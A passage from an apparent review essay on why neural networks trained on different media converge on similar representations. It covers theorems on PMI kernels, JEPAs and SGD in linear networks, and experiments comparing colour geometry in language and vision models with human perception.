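With three dimensions, the whitened encoder puts the seasons at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all equally far from each other. The ring disappears because whitening makes the alternating pattern as large as the two stronger ones. More generally, if a whitened encoder has one dimension fewer than there are events, the dot product of any two different events is −1, however often they occur together.

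Real encoders have far fewer dimensions than there are events to represent, so they would not reach this extreme. But two JEPAs of different widths would have different kernels even if both were trained perfectly on the same data, whereas the PMI kernel doesn't depend on width once the encoder is wide enough to represent it exactly.

All four kernels have the same eigenvectors only because the seasons form a regular ring. In a less regular world, taking the logarithm changes the eigenvectors as well as their weights. The endpoints stay close to each other if events are equally common and associations are weak, since log r is close to r − 1 when the ratio r is near 1.

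### When positive pairs differ between media

Theorem 2 covers media with the same event frequencies but different positive pairs. Let K₁ and K₂ be the two normalized matrices, and let δ be the gap between the k-th correlation of K₂ and the next one. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two encodings is at most

(2√2 / δ) × min( √k ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂ , ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F ).

The first norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference, and the second is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far eigenvectors can turn when a matrix changes. The gap matters because a small change in the data can swap the order of two patterns of nearly equal strength, and the encoder may have room for only one of them.

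The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example where half of the text's positive pairs are unrelated, two-dimensional encodings of the photographs and words still match exactly. Yet the photographs' gap of 0.24 gives a bound of 3.7, although no two whitened encodings in two dimensions can be more than 2 apart after the best rotation. In 300 random worlds that Balestriero and LeCun simulated, the true distance never exceeded 18 per cent of the bound. The theorem guarantees that small enough mismatches cause little error, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the error's size.

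Theorem 3 gives the cost of encoding nuisance. For a whitened encoder f, let C be the covariance matrix of its average vector for each event, and let

ρ(f) = trace(C^(1/2)) / k.

If each coordinate depends only on the event or only on nuisance, ρ is the share of coordinates that depend on the event. For two encoders of different media, the mean squared distance after the best rotation is at least 2k(1 − ρ) and at most 2k, where ρ is the smaller of the two encoders' values. The proof of the lower bound relies on the nuisance in a photograph being independent of the nuisance in its caption once the event is given, so whatever one encoder records about nuisance can't correlate with anything in the other.

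In the example of the two cameras, an encoder with three coordinates uses one for tint, whose correlation is 0.8. Its ρ is therefore 2/3, and its squared distance from any whitened text encoder is at least 2 out of a possible 6. If the encoder has two more coordinates, it uses them for products of tint with a season contrast, because their correlations of 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35 are higher than the alternating season pattern's 0.20. Three of the five coordinates then carry nuisance, and the squared distance is at least 6 out of a possible 10. A wider encoder can therefore agree less with an encoder of another medium if its positive pairs share nuisance.

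Theorem 4 covers encoders trained on pairs of crops from the same photograph. It defines an induced distribution over events, which gives how often a positive pair joins an observation of one event to an observation of another. If the pairs retain little nuisance and hardly mix it with the event, the encoder comes close to the top patterns of this distribution. Balestriero and LeCun point out that the distribution's shape then depends on which crops happen to look alike in the data. They recommend forming pairs from separate observations of one scene, and their training experiments support this advice.

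The theorems do not cover JEPAs that predict one vector from the other with a learned network, as world models for robots do. LeJEPA, the method used in the experiments, pushes the vectors towards a full Gaussian distribution, but Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness only for whitening. The theorems still require that each observation identify its event, which a caption of a photograph rarely does.

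### Convergence caused by noisy training

The best solution of a next-token model leaves the kernel open, because the model can stretch one set of vectors and shrink the other. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a simpler network with the same freedom and show that training can remove it. Their embedded deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices:

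output = M_out W_D … W₁ M_in x.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D. The invertible matrices M_in and M_out stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks receive the same data in different forms, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible. Both learn to predict the same labels by minimizing squared error. The labels are a linear function of x plus independent noise.

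Many settings of the weights are equally good, because inserting any invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next leaves the output unchanged. But this changes the kernel of the hidden layer between them, so almost all of the best solutions have different hidden-layer kernels.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights in finite steps, each based on a few examples. To a first approximation, it minimizes the average loss plus the learning rate times the mean squared gradient. As the learning rate approaches zero, the second term only determines which of the lowest-loss solutions SGD reaches. Stretching a hidden layer enlarges the gradient for the weights after it and shrinks the gradient for the weights before it, so the total mean squared gradient is lowest when the two are balanced.

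A small case shows why the balance doesn't depend on the form of the input. Suppose two networks with two layers each learn to reproduce a pair of independent numbers with variance 1, and the labels have independent noise of variance 1. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 2x₂). Write B's hidden vector as (a₁x₁, a₂x₂). The loss is the same for any non-zero a₁ and a₂, because the second layer can undo the scaling. The mean squared gradient is proportional to

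2(a₁² + a₂²) + 5(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²).

It is lowest at a₁ = a₂ = 1.26. For network A, the 5 becomes a 2, and a₁ = a₂ = 1. The two hidden vectors are proportional, so the kernels match up to scale. Doubling x₂ changed only the total size of the input, 1 + 4 = 5, which affects both coordinates equally.

Ziyin and Chuang prove the general result, which holds for networks of different widths and depths, provided that they are wide enough for the task. Every hidden layer of either network has the same kernel as every other, up to a constant factor. They list six ways in which this can fail:

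- **Weight decay.** This also selects a solution, but one that depends on the form of the input. In the small case, network B's hidden vector becomes (x₁, 1.41x₂), while A's stays at (x₁, x₂).
- **Gradient flow.** With infinitely small steps and no noise, certain differences between neighbouring layers never change, so each network keeps traces of its starting weights.
- **Transformed labels.** Applying different invertible transformations to the two networks' labels changes their hidden layers.
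- **Incomplete training.** A network may settle at a saddle point, where it has learned only part of the task.
- **Different data.** Each network's input may contain features that the other's lacks and that affect the labels.
- **The edge of stability.** The loss may rise so steeply around the shared solution that training with finite steps can't stay there.

Weight decay is common in practice, but image and text networks usually learn different tasks, so the condition on labels is the bigger obstacle to explaining why they agree. The proof also doesn't use co-occurrence statistics. Its shared kernel is the kernel of the input after rescaling to equal variance in every direction, reweighted by how strongly each direction predicts the labels and how noisy those labels are.

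The result is still useful as evidence that training can determine the kernel even when the loss does not. Ziyin and Chuang note that their balance condition for neighbouring matrices applies wherever two matrices affect the output only through their product, including the query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers. But they acknowledge that real models agree much less than the theorem predicts, with a centred kernel alignment of around 0.2 rather than 1.

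### A table of objects and attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that the linear network is too simple, since a trained network whose layers all match amounts to a single layer. They propose that networks share a sparse table, which lists a small number of attributes for each object. In their model, the vector of an object X is

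f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η.

Z(X) has a 1 for each attribute that X has and a 0 for the rest, and it is the same for every network. The other terms vary between networks. M(X) gives each attribute a strength, the columns of A are the directions that represent the attributes, and η is noise. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The seasons fit a table with four attributes. Winter has short, lengthening days, spring has long, lengthening days, summer has long, shortening days, and autumn has short, shortening days. Neighbouring seasons share one attribute, and opposite seasons share none. If the attributes have equal strengths and perpendicular directions, each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite, and the seasons again form a square.

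The attribute account and the PMI kernel give different results for things that are alike but seldom occur together. In the three-word language, coffee and tea have the lowest PMI of any pair. A table of attributes, like the next-token model, would put them close together because both are hot drinks.

Bangachev and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are close neighbours, while the rest of the geometry can differ. For example, suppose all attributes have equal strength, and overlapping directions and noise change a similarity by at most 0.1. Two objects that share at least half of their attributes then have a similarity of at least 0.4. Any two objects with a similarity of 0.4 share at least 30 per cent of their attributes.

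This guarantee weakens quickly when strengths vary. In sparse codes with 8,192 possible attributes, fitted to photographs and captions from the COCO dataset, the strength at the 95th percentile was 5 to 23 times the strength at the 5th. Even at a ratio of 5, for any cut-off that the first half of the result can guarantee, the second half implies less than 5 per cent shared attributes. The proof therefore explains how neighbourhoods could agree in an idealized case, but evidence for real networks has to come from experiments.

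#### Tests with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bangachev and colleagues trained one for each of 30 representations from language models, text embedders, image encoders and image–text models. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with 32 active at a time for text models, 64 for image–text models and 128 for image models. They then compared the mutual nearest-neighbour scores of the sparse features with those of the original vectors on COCO, using ten neighbours and samples of 1,000 items.

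The sparse features agreed more than the original vectors for most pairs of models, especially across media. The gain was large for masked autoencoders, image models whose original vectors had agreed unusually poorly with those of other models. With 100 neighbours, however, the sparse features agreed less. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to the shared structure being local, since 100 neighbours are a tenth of each sample.

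They also matched the features of each pair of models one to one. The correlation between matched features was thousands of standard deviations above the average they got after shuffling the objects. This rules out independent features, but any shared information would produce a similar result, so it doesn't show that the features are the attributes in the theoretical model. They acknowledge that sparse autoencoders have known faults, including features that mix several meanings.

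#### Centring and word frequency

Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results to length 1 improved agreement for every pair of models on COCO. Bangachev and colleagues interpret this as removing part of each model's bias. The PMI account could also predict the improvement, because subtracting the average removes the constant that each encoder adds to its PMIs and the shifts that arise when media sample events at different rates.

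To study word frequency, they measured agreement between language models and text embedders on common English words, in groups of 500 ordered from most to least frequent. Agreement fell steadily as words became rarer, and the decline was close to linear in 1/√frequency, which is how sampling error usually grows as data become scarcer. The trend remained when they kept only words that were single tokens for every model, or only one part of speech. It was weaker when they compared two language models or two text embedders.

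This is good evidence that scarce data limits agreement, but weaker evidence about the endpoint, because PMI estimates also become less reliable for rare words.

Bangachev and colleagues raise further objections to the PMI kernel. Most concern its limits with different datasets, few dimensions and non-contrastive models, but they also argue that learning the temperature during training, as CLIP and SigLIP do, changes the best solutions. In the idealized world, where every PMI is finite, a learned temperature leaves the best scores unchanged. The objection applies when each image has only one matching caption. Any arrangement that scores every correct caption sufficiently above the wrong ones can then bring SigLIP's loss towards zero as the scale grows, so many different kernels do equally well.

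| Account | Shared object | Uniqueness | Objectives covered | Testable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | PMI of every pair of events | Up to a constant and a scale, if an exact encoder exists | Binary NCE and InfoNCE with one shared encoder | Similarities rise in a straight line with measured PMIs |
| Balestriero and LeCun | Top patterns of the normalized co-occurrence matrix | Up to rotation, for a given number of dimensions and with a gap after the last pattern kept | Whitened JEPAs; spectral contrastive learning, with rescaled patterns | Agreement improves when both media pair the same events and the pairs share no nuisance |
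| Ziyin and Chuang | Input with equalized variance, weighted by its relation to the labels | Left open by the loss; SGD selects a kernel up to scale | Squared error in deep linear networks with shared labels | Transforming one network's labels reduces agreement, but transforming its inputs does not |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Sparse table of objects and attributes | Not proved; shared attributes roughly determine close neighbours | No particular objective | Objects with many shared attributes are neighbours even if they seldom occur together |

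## Recovering the geometry of colour from images and text

Huh and colleagues offer one experiment on colour in support of the PMI claim. They arranged colours by how often they occur close together in photographs, arranged colour words by their vectors in language models, and compared both arrangements with human perception. Colour suits this test because psychologists have already mapped how similar different colours look to people.

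### The tools

Screens and image files represent a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). Equal steps in RGB don't look equally large. In CIELAB, a colour space designed to correct this, the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. CIELAB's three coordinates are lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow.

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. It starts with points in arbitrary places and moves them until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. For three towns 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart, the map would be a right-angled triangle. The map's orientation is arbitrary, so comparing two maps requires rotating one to align with the other, and may also require shifting, rescaling or flipping it.

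### The experiment

For the image side, Huh and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. They drew 300,000 random samples of two pixels at most 4 pixels apart, sorted the pixel colours into the cells of an RGB grid, and counted how often each pair of cells occurred. These counts gave a PMI for every pair of colours. The dissimilarity of two colours was

c − PMI(a, b),

where c is the largest PMI in the table, so that no dissimilarity is negative. Multidimensional scaling then placed the colours in three dimensions. Huh and colleagues ran it 1,000 times and kept the layout that fitted the table best.

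The text experiment used 20 colour words, each placed in three sentences. For red, these were: "The color red", "This color is red" and "The color of this thing is red". Two language models encoded the sentences: RoBERTa, which was trained to predict masked words, and SimCSE, a contrastive sentence encoder. The dissimilarity of two words was the distance between their average vectors, and multidimensional scaling again produced a three-dimensional layout.

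Huh and colleagues also assigned each word a true colour, using a study by Lindsey and Brown in which 51 people freely named 330 colour samples. A word's colour was the average CIELAB position of the samples that people had given that name.

They then fitted the layouts to CIELAB by rotating, shifting, scaling and flipping them, and displayed all four side by side. In the figure, light colours lie opposite dark ones and similar hues lie together. They conclude that learning co-occurrence in either medium "recovers roughly the same perceptual representation". Readers have to judge this by eye because neither the main text nor the experiment's appendix gives a numerical measure of fit or a comparison with shuffled colours.

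### What the image layout shows

Huh and colleagues calculated the image PMIs directly from pixels, without a neural network. The layout therefore tests whether the PMI of colours resembles perception, but not whether an image encoder would learn it.

The resemblance may also owe little to perception. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have nearly the same colour. Suppose that all colours are equally common and that the red, green and blue values of a neighbouring pixel each differ from the first pixel's by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s. Apart from edge effects, the PMI of two colours is then

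constant − d²/(2s²),

where d is their distance in RGB. Colours a distance of 2s apart have a PMI 2 lower than identical colours, and colours 3s apart have one 4.5 lower. Multidimensional scaling of this table would recover the arrangement of colours in RGB, which was not designed to match perception. If the differences between neighbours were even in some other smooth colour space, the same calculation would recover that space instead.

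The problem remains after colours are sorted into cells, because neighbouring pixels still tend to fall into the same or adjacent cells. One can therefore infer from the counts which cells are adjacent. Huh and colleagues correctly note that sorting prevents RGB distances from entering the calculation directly, since each cell is a separate symbol in the table.

RGB and CIELAB have the same broad layout, with black and white at opposite ends and the hues in the same order around the greys between them. A layout that keeps similar colours together will therefore resemble both. A useful control would measure whether the PMI layout fits CIELAB better than it fits RGB.

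Sparse sampling is also a practical difficulty. A grid with eight steps for each of the three lights has 512 cells and about 131,000 possible pairs, which leaves little more than two samples per pair. Many pairs would never occur, so their estimated PMI would be minus infinity. The appendix does not specify how fine the grid is or how such pairs are handled.

The dissimilarity also differs from the distance between an encoder's vectors. If every colour has the same PMI with itself, c − PMI(a, b) is half the *squared* distance between exact PMI vectors. In the world of seasons, the dissimilarities are 0.96 for neighbours and 1.87 for opposites, while the distances between the vectors are 1.38 and 1.93. No four points can have the dissimilarities as their distances. The closest fit is a square with sides of 1.14 and diagonals of 1.61, so the points still form a ring but the distances change.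 The image layout can therefore show the order of colours more reliably than their spacing.

### What the text layouts show

Huh and colleagues did not compute PMIs for text, for example by counting how often "red" occurs near "orange" in a corpus, so their layouts cannot show that the similarity of two colour words equals their PMI. The layouts show at most that the word vectors have a similar geometry to CIELAB. For RoBERTa, the derivation does not predict a PMI kernel anyway, because masked prediction does not determine the kernel between sentences.

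SimCSE is contrastive, but its training pairs are the wrong kind for this test. The unsupervised version, which Huh and colleagues used, encodes each sentence twice with different random parts of the network switched off, and treats the two results as a positive pair. No positive pair joins a sentence about red to a sentence about orange, so the ideal kernel doesn't show which colours are alike, just as it doesn't for pairs drawn from a single season. SimCSE also starts from a trained RoBERTa, which is probably where its arrangement of colour words comes from, so the two text layouts are not independent evidence.

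Twenty words give 190 pairwise distances, many of which only separate light colours from dark ones or reds from greens. A layout could reproduce these broad groups and still get the order within each group wrong.

The experiment does support the weaker claim that both pixels and words carry information about which colours are alike, and that this information appears without anyone labelling the colours. Testing the PMI claim itself would require the PMIs between colour words in the training text, the PMIs between colours in the training images, and the kernels of encoders trained on each.

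### The earlier study of colour words

Huh and colleagues adapted the text side from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which did measure the fit. That paper used the same naming data, in which the 51 speakers of American English produced 122 different colour terms. Removing the rarer terms left 18, which included the common names, such as "red" and "green", and others such as "maroon", "peach", "olive" and "aqua". Huh and colleagues followed the same filtering procedure but kept 20.

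Abdou and colleagues tested the large versions of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ELECTRA learns to detect words that another network has replaced. They encoded each colour term on its own, in random sentences from the web, and in sentences built from templates, such as "the red skirt is there". The templates used objects that could plausibly have many colours. They compared the models with fastText word vectors, which do not depend on context, and with vectors made from PMI counts with windows of one, two and three words.

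Their main measure compares two tables of similarities between the 18 terms, one from the model and one from CIELAB. They converted each CIELAB distance d into a similarity of e^(−0.001 d²), which levels off at large distances because colours beyond a certain point simply look different. The score is Kendall's τ, which depends on how often the two tables order two pairs of terms the same way by similarity. Without ties, a τ of 0.24 means the order matches in 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

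The other measure fits a linear map from the model's vectors to CIELAB coordinates. Its score, called selectivity, is the share of variance the map explains on unseen colour samples, minus the share it explains when the samples' colours are shuffled.

| Vectors | τ, best layer | τ, average layer | Selectivity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, template sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, template sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
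| fastText | 0.23 | one layer only | 0.72 |
| PMI, window of three words | 0.17 | one layer only | 0.71 |
| PMI, window of two words | 0.11 | one layer only | 0.70 |
| PMI, window of one word | 0.14 | one layer only | 0.72 |

RoBERTa reached the highest τ, 0.33, on terms without context, but scores in that setting varied widely from layer to layer. Its average in the template sentences was 0.14. Shuffling the colours removed the significant correlations in every setting.

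Abdou and colleagues conclude that the language models encode the colour space "markedly better" than simple co-occurrence statistics. The table supports only part of this. BERT's best layer beats the PMI vectors but barely beats fastText, and its average layer is worse than fastText. Picking the best of more than 20 layers also favours the large models, because fastText and the PMI vectors have only one score each.

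Each PMI vector lists a colour term's PMIs with the whole vocabulary, and two terms count as similar if their vectors are similar. Abdou and colleagues tested this second-order similarity, not the PMI kernel, which would contain the PMI of "red" with "orange" itself.

The high selectivity scores are weaker evidence than they look. The vector for each of the 330 colour samples was a weighted average of the vectors of the names people gave it. If half the speakers called a sample "blue" and half called it "purple", its vector lay halfway between the vectors for those two names. The mix of names already contains a good deal of information about the colour, and a linear map can recover that mix from almost any 18 different vectors, including random ones. Shuffling the samples' colours doesn't test for this, because it also breaks the link between names and colours. This may be why selectivity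 stays between 0.70 and 0.78 while τ varies much more. Shuffling the vectors among the names and then comparing τ is a fairer test. The significant results for τ are therefore better evidence that text contains the structure.

#### Model size, warm colours and fixed phrases

Larger versions of BERT generally matched CIELAB better. In template sentences, the best τ was 0.08, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.16 for the four smaller versions, from smallest to largest, and 0.24 for the large one. Huh and colleagues cite this trend as support for convergence with scale. It is based on only five models and 18 words, and the third-smallest model scored slightly lower than the second-smallest.

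Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than cool ones such as green and blue. Gibson and colleagues found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently across languages, perhaps because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds more often cool. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this bias enters texts and, through them, the models. Another, simpler explanation for the linear map's results is that English speakers use "green" and "blue" for large areas of the colour chart, so these names identify a sample's colour less precisely. Predictions were indeed somewhat worse for samples whose names left more uncertainty about their colour, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.17.

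Colour terms matched CIELAB better when they modified a wider variety of words, and less well when they often occurred in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", which seldom describe a colour. This is a problem for any attempt to derive colour geometry from word counts alone, because the counts include uses of a colour word that don't record an observation of the colour.

The good matches also came mostly from broad groups of similar colours. As in CIELAB, BERT's vector for "violet" was close to those for "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from those for "olive" and "black", but the order within such groups did not consistently match CIELAB. A three-dimensional plot of twenty words could look convincing even if only the broad groups matched.

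### Later tests of text-only models

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a test to rule out the possibility that a language model's knowledge of colour comes from memorized tables of colour codes on the web. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a prompt with 63 colour names and their RGB codes. These were the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as the area around red. The models then had to name the colours for codes from other regions.

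One control rotated the whole colour space, which gave every colour name a wrong code but kept the relations among the colours the same. Another assigned the codes at random. A model that had only memorized codes should fail after rotation, while a model that used the relations among colour words should do as well as before.

GPT-3 named 23 per cent of colours correctly with the true codes, 21 per cent after rotation and 11 per cent with random codes. GPT-2 models got at most 11 per cent in any condition. The marking was lenient ("red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red"), which may explain why the score with random codes was as high as 11 per cent. GPT-3's mistakes were also fairly close to the true colour. Its answers were on average 96 units away in RGB, compared with 175 for a random colour name.

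The result is good evidence that a large model, when given 63 examples, can use relations among colour words that it learned from text. But a model could succeed by combining many kinds of knowledge about colour words, including that "dark" and "light" are opposites, without having a kernel that resembles CIELAB.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the vectors themselves, using an OpenAI text-embedding model. Colours appeared to lie on a circle of hues rather than follow RGB or wavelength. A hue circle differs from an ordering by wavelength because it places violet and red, the two ends of the visible spectrum, next to each other. The paper describes its findings as hints from preliminary investigations. A circle also fits several explanations, since any learner that places each hue near its neighbours can produce one.

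#### Alignment that fades through the layers

The most direct challenge to the colour argument comes from Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with PaliGemma2, which also takes images. Instead of 20 words, they used two datasets of descriptions that people had written for particular colours. One has 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and the other has 21,364 more inventive names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night".

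At each layer they compared the model's kernel with a CIELAB kernel, using centred kernel alignment, which gives a score of 1 for a perfect match. The match was best in the early layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last. Small samples tend to raise the score, so they also tested random sets of 122 English descriptions. For the five text-only models, the best scores in these sets were 0.20 to 0.26, and the final-layer scores were 0.08 to 0.17.

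Descriptions with a basic colour term matched much better than those without one. In the four models tested on the full English set, the best scores were 0.31 to 0.40 for descriptions such as "bright red" and 0.07 to 0.10 for those such as "dull teal". Huh and colleagues used only common colour words, so their layouts cover the part of the vocabulary that matches best.

Loyola and colleagues also compared kernels for the same colours described in different languages. The alignment between these kernels was 0.56 to 0.71 at the start of the network and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. They conclude that the models share a geometry of how languages name colours rather than how colours look.

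Part of the early agreement may arise simply because descriptions share words. In the random sets of 122, three of the five models had their best match at layer 0, before any processing of context. At that layer, a description's vector is just the average of its word vectors. "Dark green" and "light green" contain the same word, so their vectors would be similar even if the word vectors were random, and their colours are similar too. The Spanish descriptions "verde oscuro" and "verde claro" also share a word, which makes the two languages' kernels agree. Descriptions with basic colour terms share words especially often. Single colour words, like those in the earlier studies, avoid this problem.

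Later layers may still contain the colour information despite the decline. A linear classifier using Mistral's sixth layer separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Such a classifier needs only one useful direction, whereas the kernel depends on every direction, including those that encode wording or grammar. Loyola and colleagues report that alignment with CIELAB predicts accuracy on such tasks, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were significant.

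These results are evidence against the claim that language models in general recover the perceptual arrangement of colours. They are weaker evidence against the PMI claim, which predicts agreement with the PMIs in the training text, not with CIELAB. Many of the inventive names do not identify a specific colour, so the data are far from the bijective observation that the derivation assumes. The last layer is also used for next-token prediction, whose optimum is not the PMI kernel.

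### Models that have also seen images

A text-only model that matched human colour perception would be evidence that two separate media lead to the same geometry, whereas a model also trained on images could have learned the geometry from the images. Surprisingly, Abdou and colleagues found no major differences between text-only models and two early models trained on text together with images or video, VisualBERT and VideoBERT.

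In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 14 colours written as RGB hex codes. People had rated the same colours in a classic study. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.89, and the other two models' ratings at above 0.6. Only GPT-4 had been trained on images. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings for an enlarged set of 23 colours produced the colour wheel.

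If images had caused GPT-4's advantage, it should have been largest for colour. But GPT-4 beat the average of the other two models by similar amounts on colour (0.15), musical pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). Marjieh and colleagues therefore credit its richer training on text. However, the classic colour ratings were published, so the models' training text could have included discussions of them, along with many descriptions of colour wheels.

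They also had the models choose among 15 colour names for 330 samples, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*. GPT-4 made this distinction when prompted in Russian, choosing *siniy* most often for 18 samples and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The language of the prompt thus changed the category given to the same code. One text can therefore treat as a single colour what another treats as two, a mismatch that bijective observation rules out.

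#### Matching colours without labels

A high correlation can hide poor agreement about individual colours. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test on 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They took one table of dissimilarities from 426 people with typical colour vision and another from a model, and removed the labels from both. An algorithm then looked for the matching that best preserved the dissimilarities. If it matched red with one item and orange with another, those two items should be as dissimilar as red and orange. They then restored the labels to check how many colours the algorithm had matched correctly, which would be about 1 per cent by chance.

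| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and CIELAB have similar correlations with the human ratings but very different matching rates. The stricter matching test probably exaggerates the difference, because colour tables are nearly as symmetric as the ring of seasons, and a small error can make the algorithm choose a rotated or reflected matching. Still, GPT-4's matching rate shows a detailed agreement with human judgments that the correlation alone would not have established.

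The results also weaken the case for using CIELAB as a standard. Its distances are most reliable for small differences, and Loyola and colleagues note that a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable. The human ratings in this study covered differences of every size, up to "very different". A good fit to CIELAB therefore does not guarantee agreement with people, and a network that matched human perception perfectly might fit CIELAB only moderately well.

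Kawakita and colleagues gave the models hex codes, as Marjieh and colleagues did, and analysed the models' written ratings. GPT-4's internal vectors were not available. A model can produce a rating by doing arithmetic on the codes or recalling facts about colour, so the ratings are poor evidence about the kernel. A version of GPT-4 that received patches of colour instead of codes gave similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate. The text-only GPT-3.5 matched far fewer colours, but it differed from GPT-4 in many ways besides its lack of images.

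#### Inside vision models

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) examined internal vectors in models that process images and text together. The hues formed a closed loop, but those that people call "green" were bunched together. The paper attributes this to the language model, whose word categories distort the colours that the image encoder supplies. The bunching could also reflect human colour perception. The paper compared the loop with the hue circle of HSV, a simple rearrangement of RGB in which a wide range of angles looks much the same green to people, so a model that followed perception closely would bunch the greens too. Measuring the loop against a perceptual colour space, or comparing models trained in languages that divide green and blue differently, could distinguish between the two explanations.

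Image encoders without a language model would make the cleanest comparison with text-only models. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) evaluates such encoders against COLIBRI, a model of human colour categories in which a colour can belong partly to several categories. COLIBRI can therefore represent the blurred boundary between green and blue, which a distance in CIELAB or a single colour name cannot. The paper also cites studies suggesting that training data and objectives affect agreement with people more than model size does. If that holds for colour, larger networks alone would not bring image and text encoders to the same arrangement of colours.

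## Predicting circles, timelines and maps from word counts

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues start from counts of how often words occur together in text, which Huh and colleagues did not use when comparing layouts of colours. From these counts they derive the shape that a family of related words should form, then look for it in word vectors and language models. Researchers had already found these shapes in language models, where the months lie on a circle, years lie along a curve, and a linear map can recover the latitude and longitude of cities.

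### Why the months form a circle

The premise is that two months occur together, relative to chance, at a rate that depends only on the time between them. January and February should then have the same co-occurrence ratio as July and August. If r(d) is the ratio for two months that are d months apart, by the shorter way round the year, then

P(a, b) = P(a) P(b) r(d).

The PMI is log r(d), so it also depends only on d. The same is true of M*, the compressed version of PMI that a simplified word2vec learns. Both tables are therefore circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

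The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. Give each month a value that rises and falls as a cosine over the year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the values, in which months at equal distances have equal weights. If a month is at angle θ on the wave, the months at equal distances before and after it contribute

cos(θ − φ) + cos(θ + φ) = 2 cos φ cos θ,

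which is the original value, cos θ, times a constant. The whole sum is therefore a constant times cos θ, so the table only rescales the wave. The same holds for a sine.

Each season is a quarter turn from the next, so over the four seasons a cosine takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and a sine takes 0, 1, 0, −1. These are the two leading eigenvectors of the seasons' PMI kernel. They have equal eigenvalues, so using them as coordinates spaces the seasons evenly around a circle. The much weaker alternating pattern is a wave with two cycles a year.

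With twelve months, the leading pair of waves moves each month 30 degrees further round a circle. The next pair moves 60 degrees a month and goes round twice a year. Their sizes depend on how quickly the association between months fades. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the counts in Wikipedia well. If positions in the year run from −1 to 1 and the association decays as e^(−d/σ), a wave that varies as cos(kx) has an amplitude of about

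√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where k is π for one cycle a year and 2π for two. A decay time of three months corresponds to σ = 0.5, and the two-cycle wave then has 56 per cent of the amplitude of the one-cycle wave. In a three-dimensional plot, it bends the circle into a saddle, like the edge of a Pringles crisp.

The exponential curve does not fit the diagonal entries, which measure each month's association with itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues point out that changing all these entries by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue equally, so the waves keep their order. But the shift changes the ratios between the eigenvalues, so the theory's predictions of the waves' shapes are more secure than its predictions of their relative sizes.

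A circle is also weak evidence for PMI in particular. PMI, M* and the plain co-occurrence ratio are all functions of d, so their tables have the same waves as eigenvectors and differ only in their eigenvalues. Measuring the amplitudes could distinguish them, but a circle alone shows only that the statistics have the symmetry.

### Years, states and linear decoding

Historical years have a first and a last member, so the table for them doesn't wrap round. With exponential decay, the patterns are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. If the years run from −1 to 1, half of the patterns are sin(kx) with

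tan k = −σk,

and the other half are cos(kx) minus its average, with

tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²).

If the association between years decays over 80 years, the first pattern completes 0.73 of a cycle between 1700 and 2020, and the second completes 1.11. Plotting one against the other gives an open loop. Later patterns oscillate faster and have smaller amplitudes, which explains the ripples that other researchers had seen in the curves that represent years in language models.

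The Wikipedia word vectors follow these curves, with kinks at the years of the two world wars. So many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks slightly.

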